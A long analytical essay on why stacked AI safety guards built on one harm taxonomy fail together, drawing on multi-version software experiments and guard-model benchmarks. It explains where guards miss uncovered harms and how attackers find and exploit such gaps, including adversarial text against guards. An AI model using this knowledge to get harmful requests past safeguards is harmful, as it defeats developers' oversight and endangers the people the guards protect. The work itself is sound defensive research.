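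The exchange raises the share of covered cases that get past all three layers from 0.0125% to 0.05%, but it lowers the share of uncovered cases that get through from 85.7% to 27.1%. It therefore reduces the total share of harmful cases that get through unless q is below about 0.064%, or roughly one harmful case in 1,600.

The break-even value of q falls sharply as layers are added. With two layers, the same exchange helps only if q is above 1.2%, because the one remaining layer of the original kind still misses a good deal of covered harm. With four layers, the threshold is about 0.003%. A developer who already has several layers built on one taxonomy therefore has less to lose by changing what one of them is designed to detect.

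The new specification has to include what the old one leaves out. A different author or number of categories would not be enough. If the replacement guard missed 90% of the uncovered harm instead of 30%, the joint miss rate would be 1.67%, hardly better than before.

Correcting the original taxonomy might work just as well. If its developers added enough of the missing harms to reduce q from 2% to 0.67%, the original three layers would also miss 0.59%. That is probably easier when the developers know what is missing. A second specification could also protect against omissions they have not noticed.

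### What the assumptions do

The assumption of independence within each group is probably wrong because covered cases also differ in difficulty, the problem Eckhardt and Lee identified. Suppose a tenth of them are disguised, like the request presented as a puzzle about a character in a novel, and each original layer misses 41% of these but only 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 5% of covered cases on average, but three layers together now let through 0.69% of covered harm instead of 0.0125%. The stack's joint miss rate rises to 2.39%, and more than a quarter of the missed harm is covered harm.

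Disguises can also move the break-even point. If the replacement guard misses 65% of the disguised cases and 15% of the others, its average miss rate is still 20%, but the exchange is worthwhile only when q is above about 0.69%, more than ten times the earlier figure. The assumed 2% is still above that threshold. If the replacement instead misses 20% of disguised and undisguised cases alike, it catches many of the disguised requests that get past the other two layers, and the exchange is worthwhile even if the taxonomy has no gap. Bishop and colleagues make a related point about their reactor, where a channel that is equally likely to fail on every demand fails independently of the other channel, however much the difficulty of demands varies for that other channel. They also warn that their results are too optimistic if difficulty varies within a type.

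Independence matters for uncovered harm too. The layers may catch 5% of it because those cases resemble something on the list, such as a tracking request that mentions a home address. If all the layers catch the same 5%, extra layers catch none of the rest, and the joint miss rate stays at about 1.9% whether there are three layers or thirty.

The miss rate also depends on the blocking rule. If the stack blocked a case only when at least two of the three layers flagged it, the original stack would miss 2.7% of harmful cases and the exchange would raise this to 4.0%. The new guard would often be the only layer to flag uncovered harm, so the stack would not block it. Littlewood and colleagues likewise found that mixing methods can make a majority-vote system worse. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the wrong result more likely.

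Letting any layer block a case avoids that problem but produces more false alarms, which the formula leaves out, so a guard that blocked every request would get a perfect score. If each of the original layers blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the stack blocks about 3%. If the replacement guard blocks 5%, the total rises to nearly 7%, and a developer might reasonably reject the exchange. The formula also counts every harmful case equally, so a developer who considers the uncovered cases less serious than the covered ones would need a larger q to justify the exchange.

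The software models describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, point out that such an average is not the joint failure probability of one particular pair. Two layers in a finished stack could fail together much more or less often than the average pair. To estimate how often they do, the developer would have to run both on the same cases and count the cases that both miss.

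### When requests move toward the gap

q depends on what people ask for, so it can change even if the developer doesn't change the stack. If the man gets his timetable, he may ask for another one and tell his friends that it worked. Someone whose request for a listed harm is refused may give up or try something else. Deliberate attackers systematically test many kinds of request and repeat the ones that succeed. All of this raises the uncovered share of harmful cases.

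The table uses the same assumed miss rates with different values of q, and assumes independence within the two groups.

| Uncovered share of harmful cases (q) | One original layer misses | Three original layers miss | Two original layers and the replacement miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.055% | 0.064% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.73% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 42.9% | 13.6% |

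The original stack is slightly better than the mixed one in the first row. By the last row it misses more than three times as much as the mixed stack, although none of the layers has changed.

A developer may be slow to notice the rise, because a record of blocked requests contains few examples of the kinds of harm that the stack usually lets through. With q at 2%, only about 0.3% of the harmful requests that the original three layers block are uncovered. An estimate of q based on those requests would be about a seventh of the true value.

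Attackers would adapt to the mixed stack too, by looking for harms that both specifications leave out. The replacement guard might do no better than the other two on those harms.

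## What multi-version software experiments found

Programs written from one specification can fail together because the specification is faulty or because the programmers made similar mistakes in following it. The formulas for joint failure are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. From the late 1970s, software engineers ran experiments in which they could sometimes tell the two causes apart, and in 2026 two research groups ran similar experiments with programs written by AI models.

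### Faults that came from the specification

In an early experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, researchers obtained three reactor shutdown programs, written in different programming languages from the same specification. Bishop reports that they found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing, the checks a program must pass before anyone uses it, removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of the 12 from the specification. Specification faults therefore made up 12% of all faults before acceptance testing and 56% (10 of 18) afterward.

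Testing probably had this effect because testers usually check a program against its specification. They can see when the program breaks a rule, but they have nothing definite to check when the rule is missing or unclear. The main weaknesses in the KFK specification were of this kind, and they led programmers to make wrong choices that others could easily make too. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

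In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program under good quality control. When the researchers ran the three programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs each, so the teams had often filled the gaps in the same requirements differently.

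Guard models may vary less than programmers in how they fill gaps in a specification. When there is no rule for a certain sensor reading, a programmer still has to write something, and three programmers may make three different guesses. Guards told to answer "safe" when no rule applies would all give the same answer, if they followed that instruction.

A follow-up to PODS measured how strongly particular faults were linked. The researchers took early versions of the programs, which contained both programming faults and specification faults, and switched the faults on one pair at a time. For each pair, they divided the rate at which the two faults caused failures together by the rate expected if the faults were independent. Most of the pairs with high ratios involved the known faults in the requirements.

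Some of the remaining pairs had nothing obvious in common, and the researchers eventually traced their link to the structure of the task. One output was 1 if any of several conditions held. A program that evaluated one condition wrongly would still give the right output whenever another condition held, so its error could appear only when all the others were false. An unrelated error in a second program was hidden in the same way, so both errors appeared on the same inputs. If a correct program outputs 0 on one input in a hundred, two such faults cause failures together about a hundred times as often as they would if they were independent. Programs can therefore fail together even when the specification is correct and their mistakes are different.

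Later experiments suggest that organisers can prevent many specification faults. In a NASA experiment with twenty programs for an aircraft's inertial sensors, each team asked an average of 150 questions about the specification. Many of the finished programs had nearly identical faults, largely because the teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem. By one estimate, groups of three programs still failed about a quarter as often as single programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* seems to describe the same programs, since it also reports twenty versions and seven similar faults. Most of the seven faults were trivial and easy to detect with proper testing. Ambiguities in the specification caused the two difficult ones.

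Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles ran a flight-control experiment with six programs written in six languages. Whenever someone found a problem in the specification, a coordinator sent the correction to every team and checked that each team had acted on it. Only two of the 93 faults were both shared and related to the specification. Illegible text caused one, and a failure to respond to a correction caused the other. In the next flight-control experiment, the teams asked an average of 11 questions each, and no specification-related faults remained after acceptance testing.

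However, answering teams' questions can make their work less independent. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) describe an example from Boeing's 7J7, a project that led to the flight controls of the 777, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. The separate teams needed so many clarifications of the requirements that they lost their independence. Questions also help only with problems that someone notices. A programmer will ask about a confusing sentence but has less reason to ask about a danger the specification never mentions.

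### Similar mistakes under a reviewed specification

The best-known experiment in this field points to the other cause. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the Launch Interceptor Program from the same specification. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, generated to resemble real use.

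The programs were fairly reliable, failing on an average of about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. But they failed on the same inputs far too often for their failures to be independent. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson attributed these joint failures to similar programming mistakes. According to Bishop, they ruled out the specification mainly because it had gone through careful independent review and built on an earlier experiment with the same problem. These are good reasons, but they come from reading the document. The researchers did not test the explanation more directly by having another group of students work from a different specification.

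The choice of problem may have made the result look worse than usual. The launch decision combines many conditions in the same way that hid errors in the PODS programs. Bishop estimates that this alone could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as they would be if versions failed independently, and he calls the program something of a worst case in this respect.

Critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, argued that a stricter development method would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the experiment. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed to NASA's twenty programs, whose developers had used a method close to the one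 the critics recommended. The researchers who tested those programs also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

The critics often counted identical faults, which Knight and Leveson considered the wrong measure. The reliability of a system with several programs depends on whether they fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment looked unrelated, and sometimes lay in quite different parts of the programs. Even so, combining programs cut failures from 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for groups of three.

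### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, the software that lets the model write, run and revise code. The researchers used five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with a total of 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. Every agent received the original specification, 15 examples of inputs and outputs, and a function for comparing numbers, but no suggested algorithm.

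Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair the programs that failed. This probably made little difference to the measured overlap, because only four of the 21 rejected attempts gave wrong answers. Of the other 17, twelve produced no usable program and five crashed immediately.

The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared each result with that of a reference program they had written. They counted a failure if any of the 241 output bits differed. Twenty-seven programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115.36 if the programs had failed independently.

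The ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap. The worst program accounts for most of the 115 coincident failures expected by chance, because it failed so often. Among the 13 Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, while independence would predict 2.7.

Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

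The published counts exactly fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those programs failed on no others. In this pattern, two more programs shared ten failures, one failed only on inputs that no other program failed on, and the other 27 never failed.

This pattern explains the benefits and limits of voting. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and took the majority result of each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. The table sorts the groups by how many of the eighteen programs they contain.

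| Members from the eighteen | Number of groups | Inputs on which the majority fails | Inputs on which all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 11,890 | 0 (10 in 46 of the groups) | 0 |
| Two | 4,590 | 419 | 0 |
| Three | 816 | 419 | 419 |

Voting worked well against unusual failures. No group had more than 419 failures, because the other two members could outvote the worst program on nearly all of its 10,469 failures. But much of the improvement in the average came from that one program, and without it the average would have fallen from about 173 to 123. Voting gave no protection against the shared failures in the 31% of groups that contained at least two of the eighteen.

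In their introduction and conclusion, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but when they analyze the faulty code, they mainly find mistakes in implementing the specification.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circumcircle has a radius of about 20. A program that used the circumcircle could wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

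The specification also contained a real ambiguity, which had a smaller effect. Programmers could test either an angle or 360 degrees minus that angle. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers under the comparison the specification required, which tolerates small rounding differences. Other faults were plain errors, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification asked for the distance to an infinite line.

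The two accounts may differ because Ron and colleagues group "hard" parts of a specification with ambiguous ones. A more detailed specification could have warned programmers not to use the circumcircle, but the existing one contained enough information to get the geometry right, because 27 programs written from it agreed with the reference program on all one million inputs. The main shared failure therefore resembles a guard's failure to recognise a disguised request that its policy clearly prohibits. It fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

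### Twelve models and clearly stated problems

A second study from 2026 makes it harder to blame the specification for all joint failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 problems from programming contests. They chose contest problems because the instructions are precise and allow only one correct behaviour. The models wrote solutions in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional approaches. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and examined the rest.

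On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of solutions still shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, about 72% did. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that groups of three achieved 43% of the gain voting would have produced if failures had been independent, and groups of five achieved 44%.

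The choice of model mattered most. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages had less effect, and mixing prompts had almost none. The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% in groups of three. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

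The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. For one problem involving the arrangement of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs that seem to fail differently can therefore share a mistake, and a new set of inputs might make them fail together.

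Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. The overlap might be smaller among today's best systems. The study nevertheless supports Knight and Leveson's view that programmers with clear instructions still make similar mistakes. (Nogueira and colleagues themselves list shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes of the 1986 result, which is not how Knight and Leveson explained it.)

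### Programs written from different specifications

If a shared specification causes some joint failures, an obvious response is to write more than one, but few researchers have tried this. Regulators have long recognised the problem with shared specifications. Ashmore and colleagues quote US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that programs developed from the same requirements may not fail independently, and the main assurance standard for aircraft software contains a similar warning.

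The main attempt is NASA's first-generation experiment, in which John Kelly and Avizienis obtained 18 programs from three specifications. One specification was in ordinary English, one in PDL, a structured design notation, and one in OBJ, a formal language with precise mathematical meaning. According to Knight and Leveson's summary, single programs failed on 27% of the 100 test inputs, and groups of three failed on 20%.

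This small improvement is weak evidence about diverse specifications. If every program failed independently on 27% of inputs, a majority of three would still fail on about 18%, so the programs may have been too unreliable for voting to help much. Knight and Leveson add that nobody tested whether the failures were independent and that the inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The experiment also did not include a comparison with 18 programs all written from one specification.

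A more basic objection is that one person wrote all three specifications. Using different notations could expose an ambiguous sentence, because the writer has to choose a meaning in a formal language. But a writer who has not thought of a hazard will omit it from the English, PDL and OBJ versions. PODS had a similar limitation. Bishop's table lists two specifications for its three programs, but he traces every fault to the requirements, which suggests that both specifications had the same omissions. Two guard policies in different formats may likewise derive from one list of harms.

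Another research group used two specifications to find faults in the specifications themselves. Separate authors wrote them in a formal language, and the researchers compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. A disagreement revealed a fault in at least one specification, which the authors could then correct. Correcting the faults this way removes the diversity between the specifications. The method could help a developer who has two draft taxonomies, but it cannot find a hazard that both authors missed.

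Bishop doubts that developers should routinely use diverse specifications. He notes that formal notations reduced faults from incompleteness and ambiguity, but is unsure whether using several specifications reduces shared design faults. He also sees a risk that the specifications will not be equivalent, so two programs could each follow their own specification correctly and still give different answers. He concludes that in practice engineers would use a single good specification method unless they could prove the alternatives mathematically equivalent.

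### When the layers do not have to agree

Non-equivalence is a serious problem when programs' outputs are put to a vote. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same section of track. A railway control program may stop the first and let the second pass, or do the reverse. Both choices are safe, but the system has to settle on one. If one specification gives priority to the first train and another to the second, correct programs will disagree, and voting on each signal separately could produce a dangerous combination of signals. Nogueira and colleagues avoided a similar difficulty by excluding six contest problems that allowed more than one correct answer.

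Canada's CANDU reactor design has two different computer systems, each with its own shutdown mechanism. Either can stop the reactor on its own, so the designers did not need a vote between them. If one system has a slightly lower temperature limit, it will act first. The operators may lose some electricity to an unnecessary shutdown, but the disagreement does not leave the reactor running in a dangerous state.

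Bishop uses a simple calculation to compare a majority vote among three programs with a pair that shuts the plant down whenever its members disagree. Let p be the probability that a program has no faults. The vote is sure to give correct results if at least two programs are fault-free, which has a probability of p²(3 − 2p). The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has a probability of (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, the vote has a 97% chance of being sure to give correct results, and the pair has a 99% chance of being sure to be safe, with one fewer program.

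The coding-agent results show the same difference. In 4,590 groups, two faulty programs outvoted a correct one on 419 inputs. If one dissenting program had been enough to stop the process, the correct one would have prevented all of those failures. Only the 816 groups made up entirely of programs from the eighteen would still have failed.

A safeguard stack in which any layer can block a request resembles the CANDU design. Suppose one guard applies a privacy policy that allows the analysis of public posts, and another applies a policy on abuse between partners that prohibits compiling someone's routine. The first guard would allow the man's request for a timetable of his former partner's evenings, and the second would block it. One block is enough, so nobody has to decide which guard is right before the stack responds. For this purpose, the reason for having two policies is that they differ,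 since equivalent policies would have the same gap.

Non-equivalent policies can still cause unwanted refusals, because the stack prohibits everything that any of its policies prohibits. The strictest policy therefore determines the outcome in borderline cases, even if its author knew little about the product's other uses. A developer can avoid some of these refusals by limiting each policy to harms it describes well and testing it on legitimate requests.

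The original objection also applies wherever layers have to agree, for example when a company closes an account only if two monitoring systems flag it. It applies to training data too, when developers keep an example only if several models give it the same label. If only one of those models has a policy that covers the timetable, it will disagree with the others, and the developers will discard the example.

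### Omissions that the tests could not register

All these experiments needed an oracle, a source of correct answers for deciding when a program had failed. Ron and colleagues used a reference program, which they checked with 82 tests covering the specification. They therefore describe their results as measuring implementation faults relative to a fixed specification and a fixed oracle.

Suppose the launch specification had omitted a rule against firing at passenger aircraft. The students' programs, the coding agents' programs and the reference program would all have lacked the rule. Given radar data describing an airliner, all of them might have ordered a launch, and the researchers would have recorded that all of them had passed. They would have recorded a failure only for a program that did not order a launch. Safety tests that developers build from their own harm taxonomy have the same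 weakness.

PODS could reveal some omissions because the researchers compared the programs' outputs. If a missing rule led one team to guess differently from the other two, the outputs differed and someone investigated. The method could not reveal an omission that all three teams had handled in the same way. Even a separate acceptance test gave limited protection. When the researchers later repeated the comparison with more versions, they found that the original programs, which everyone had considered perfect, shared a fault and that the acceptance test had also been wrong.

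Nogueira and colleagues generated their test inputs from the problem descriptions and took the expected answers from human-written solutions. They argue that a missing test would affect all the programs similarly and so would hardly change the comparison between them. This is a reasonable defence for comparing models, but not for finding failures that all the models share, because a missing test hides any shared failure it would have caught.

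Researchers have tried to get round this by introducing specification errors on purpose. In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), Voas and Kassab used five student programs that controlled the traffic lights at one junction. They changed an internal result by the same amount in each program, as if the specification had contained a wrong formula, and checked whether the majority vote changed. It did in 23% of the cases where the programs had originally agreed on a majority answer. The rule for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive. Some shared errors therefore had no effect on the vote, and engineers could use the method to find which rules they most needed to check.

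This was a small test on what Voas and Kassab call a toy example. It also covered only wrong rules in the specification. They could not easily simulate an incomplete specification because their method alters a calculation that each program already performs, and a missing rule leaves no calculation to alter.

The experiments therefore give good evidence about ambiguous documents and difficult tasks, but almost none about how often programs fail together because a requirement is missing. According to Shape of Code, no known published study measures how much the shared specification contributes to common mistakes. To count failures caused by a missing requirement, researchers would need a way to judge, independently of the specification, what the program should have done.

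## Harms that are missing from the taxonomy

The software experiments could not count failures caused by a missing requirement, but researchers who test guard models can measure them in two ways. They can test a guard against rules from documents its developers did not use, or they can remove a topic from its training data and check whether the guard still flags harmful requests on that topic. Both tests give a rough estimate of the share of uncovered harm that a layer misses, which the earlier calculations assumed to be 95%.

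### Testing guards on rules for lawyers

*Poly-Guard* uses GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance and law. Models with weak safety training then write requests that break these rules. *Poly-Guard* pairs each harmful request with a harmless rewrite on the same subject, so a guard cannot tell the two apart by subject alone. It tests 19 guards on these requests.

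The legal rules come from bodies such as state bar associations and cover misuse of AI in legal practice, for example to forge documents or fabricate evidence. For ten of the guards, the table shows how many of the harmful and harmless requests each one flagged under the rules of two bar associations. The published rates imply 225 harmful requests for the D.C. Bar and 40 for the Texas Bar, so the Texas figures are less reliable.

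| Guard | D.C. Bar, harmful | D.C. Bar, harmless | Texas Bar, harmful | Texas Bar, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2B and 9B (Google) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextMod API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | 4.4% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 24.4% | 3.6% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 66.7% | 70.2% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 89.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
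| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 59.1% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 60.9% | 5.3% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 73.3% | 12.9% | 85.0% | 2.5% |

Llama Guard 2 flagged more of the harmful requests than any other guard in the table, but it flagged harmless requests even more often, including every one in the Texas set. Llama Guard 4 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Both guards were reacting to something that the harmful and harmless versions of a request share, perhaps the mention of misconduct. A law firm could hardly use its chatbot with either guard installed.

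The larger ShieldGemma model caught about 30% of the harmful examples from messaging and posting platforms but only 1.5% across all the legal rules, which suggests a specification gap. The smaller model caught under 3% of the platform examples, so its score of zero on the legal rules is weak evidence of a problem specific to law.

The last three guards in the table each caught well over half of the harmful requests and flagged few harmless ones, which is evidence against the claim that guards miss whatever their definitions leave out. However, their taxonomies may have covered some of these harms. Many taxonomies include fraud or non-violent crime, which could cover forging a document. The results do not separate the rules that a guard's taxonomy covers from those it omits.

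Even these three guards have weaknesses in common. On the D.C. rules, WildGuard missed 39% of harmful requests, LLM Guard 41% and Granite Guardian 27%. The published results also give miss rates for eleven categories of rule, and the guards tend to do badly on the same ones. When the calculation that Bishop and colleagues used for their reactor is applied to these categories, it gives about 10% of harmful requests getting past all three guards, compared with about 4% if their misses were independent. One category accounts for two-thirds of that 10%. The stack would also flag 13% to 18% of harmless requests.

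In one category of the California Bar's rules, 14 of the 19 guards, including the three good ones, caught none of the harmful requests. The other five flagged the harmless versions at least as often as the harmful ones. The category seems to have only five harmful requests, so this may be partly chance, but a gap shared by the guards would produce the same pattern.

A guard's ability to catch such harm can also depend on where it sits in the stack. *Poly-Guard* repeated its legal tests with conversations that included a model's response, using only requests that the model had not refused. On the Texas rules, Granite Guardian's catch rate fell from 82% on prompts alone to zero on conversations, while WildGuard's rose from 74% to 76%. A developer who tested Granite Guardian only on prompts would not have learned that it missed these harms when checking whole conversations.

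On Instagram's rules, the 19 guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Half the examples are harmless, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.667. The hate speech average is only slightly higher than that, and the identity misrepresentation average is low enough to show that the guards missed most violations.

### Removing topics from the training data

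Islam and Surdeanu (2026) more directly tested how a guard handles unlisted harms in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their guard, LEG, is a small model that classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind its decision. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels unsafe prompts by topic. They then removed every training example on four randomly chosen topics and retrained the guard.

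For three of the topics, the removal made little difference. F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and other illegal activities, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. For copyright, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2. Islam and Surdeanu consider even the copyright score reasonable for a topic the model had never seen, and conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour.

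The drop for copyright is probably worse than it looks. WildGuardMix gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts, so a test on one topic may contain no safe prompts and therefore no possible false alarms. If so, LEG caught 77% of the copyright prompts when its training included copyright (an F1 of 87.3) and 45% when it didn't (62.2).

The three topics with good results were closely related to categories in the remaining data, but copyright was not. After Islam and Surdeanu removed disinformation, the guard was still trained on a category called "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". The remaining data also included cyberattacks, leaks of private information and hate speech, which share vocabulary and motives with fraud and violence.

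The guard's task in the experiment was also easier than it often is in real development. Islam and Surdeanu deleted the examples, so the guard was never trained to treat fraud or violence as acceptable. A guard trained on such examples labelled "safe" would have to overcome those labels as well as generalise from other topics.

Even so, 95% looks too pessimistic as a general estimate of how much uncovered harm a layer misses. By the same calculation, LEG missed about 2% of the disinformation prompts and 20% of the fraud prompts after the removal. The miss rate seems to depend mostly on how closely the new harm resembles something the guard has already learned.

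### Recognising that a harm is new

A guard can block a new kind of harm without showing its developer that the harm is new. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested whether models could recognise harms missing from a taxonomy. They used seven sets of harmful text and images and randomly removed half the categories from each set's taxonomy. For each harmful example, a model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted and, if not, suggest a name for the missing one.

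Two commercial models did poorly at spotting cases outside the taxonomy. Across the seven sets, F1 ranged from 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models averaged about 90 when they only had to classify text prompts as safe or unsafe. Yu and colleagues found that the models tended to force unsafe prompts into the remaining categories.

Overlapping categories probably explain some of this. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks, notes that an earlier benchmark has separate categories for economic harm and fraud, and that its categories for physical harm and illegal activity both include violence. Yu and colleagues' taxonomy similarly lists "fraud and scams" under deception and "financial fraud" under financial crime. If the test removes "financial fraud", classifying a fake investment scheme as "fraud and scams"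 is reasonable, but the test may count it as a mistake. Models may also respond as if one of the entries in a list they are given must fit.

Yu and colleagues trained a guard, also called ProGuard, by removing categories at random and rewarding it for noticing when the correct one was missing. The larger version scored between 57 and 68. The commercial models had no such training, so this shows that training helps but not that ProGuard understands harm better. Naming the missing category was harder. The researchers compared each suggested name with a bank of synonyms and scored it from 0 to 100. ProGuard's averages ranged from 6 to 33, and Gemini did better on two of the seven sets.

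Putting a case in the wrong category has little effect on blocking, but it can hide a pattern in the developer's records. If a guard files the man's request for a timetable of his former partner's routine under harassment, it still blocks the request, and the records show one more case of harassment. If a hundred other people ask for similar timetables, the records may show a rise in harassment, some privacy violations and a few cases of stalking, and nobody will notice that all of these people wanted the same thing.

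Developers also lose evidence of new harms when they prepare training data. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a small safety dataset for reasoning models that began with 41,000 instructions. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories and put whatever didn't fit under "Other", which the developers left out. They explain that this group consisted mainly of harmless instructions and borderline ones, such as political topics that countries treat differently, and that they wanted only examples everyone would consider harmful. This is a sensible way to build a clean dataset, but it would also remove examples of a new harm, since those would end up in "Other" too. Yu and colleagues had three models label each unsafe example and discarded it if no two agreed on a category, which removed about 7% of the examples from a dataset meant for recognising new risks.

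### Which new harms resemble old ones

A familiar harm usually has recognisable signs even when the method is new. A scam on a new payment app still involves a false promise and a request for money. Threats and insults are also easy to recognise in a new setting because the wording is hostile.

LEG shows how much a guard can rely on wording. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words in each prompt that LEG scored as most unsafe, F1 fell from 87 to 77 for the base version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, and from 87 to 40 for the one trained and tested on another dataset, Aegis 2.0. A guard like this can recognise an unlisted harm if people describe it in words that also appear in descriptions of listed harms.

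Copyright violations often lack words that mark them as unsafe. A request to write out the next chapter of a novel reads the same whether the novel is two hundred years old or came out last month. Even after training on copyright examples, LEG scored only 48 at highlighting unsafe words on this topic, compared with at least 67 on every other topic.

Other harms depend on facts about the user. A message that begins "I am Dr Patel from the clinic" is harmless if Dr Patel wrote it, which may be why the guards did badly on identity misrepresentation. Some rules for lawyers probably have the same problem, because an ordinary request can become misconduct when a lawyer makes it on behalf of a particular client.

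Harm can also build up over many messages or actions, none of which looks unsafe. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, quotes a user who gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using the system almost every day. It defines dependence by what the chatbot displaces, not simply by how often someone uses it. A guard that checks one message at a time misses this pattern, because a message such as a teenager saying good night looks harmless on its own. The study also reports sexual harassment by the chatbots, which a guard is much more likely to recognise because it resembles the sexual content that most taxonomies list.

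AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf, pose a similar problem. Reading a file, compressing it and sending it to an outside address are routine steps, but together they may amount to theft. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks and taxonomies for agents leave out some risks or hardly represent them. Its taxonomy classifies each risk by its source, how the agent fails and the real-world damage, so a developer who has never seen a failure may still recognise the damage. *KSAFE-MM* likewise sorts risks by how the harm arises instead of by topic, partly because missing entries are hard to spot in a flat list of topics.

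Attackers may also find it easier to get past a guard when the harm is less clearly prohibited. *Poly-Guard* added adversarial text to requests that break the EU's AI Act. The attacks succeeded more often on risks that the Act regulates less strictly than on practices it bans outright. WildGuard hardly ever failed on the banned practices but failed noticeably more often on the others. A guard that happens to catch a plain request for an unlisted harm may therefore miss the same request when an attacker disguises it.

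### How a harm gets a category

A harm can go unblocked for a long time even after someone has documented it. It may be missing from the specification by oversight, included but poorly tested, or deliberately left out. Only the first is purely a specification gap, and actual cases often combine these causes.

Misinformation on Instagram is one harm missing from the taxonomy. *Poly-Guard* tested four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 categories of harm from Instagram's rules. The F1 score on misinformation rose from 0.045 for the first version to 0.692 for the fourth, while the average over all the categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. The improvement took up to two years, from the first version in 2023 to the test in 2025.

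Meta owns Instagram, and the platform's rules named this harm. If Llama Guard's taxonomy left it out at first, Meta knew about the harm but had not included it in the guard's specification. The omission may have been deliberate, since other developers also use Llama Guard and Meta may not have wanted a general product to enforce a social network's rules. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger underlying model. But a developer who compared Instagram's rules with Llama Guard's taxonomy in 2023 could have seen the difference without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

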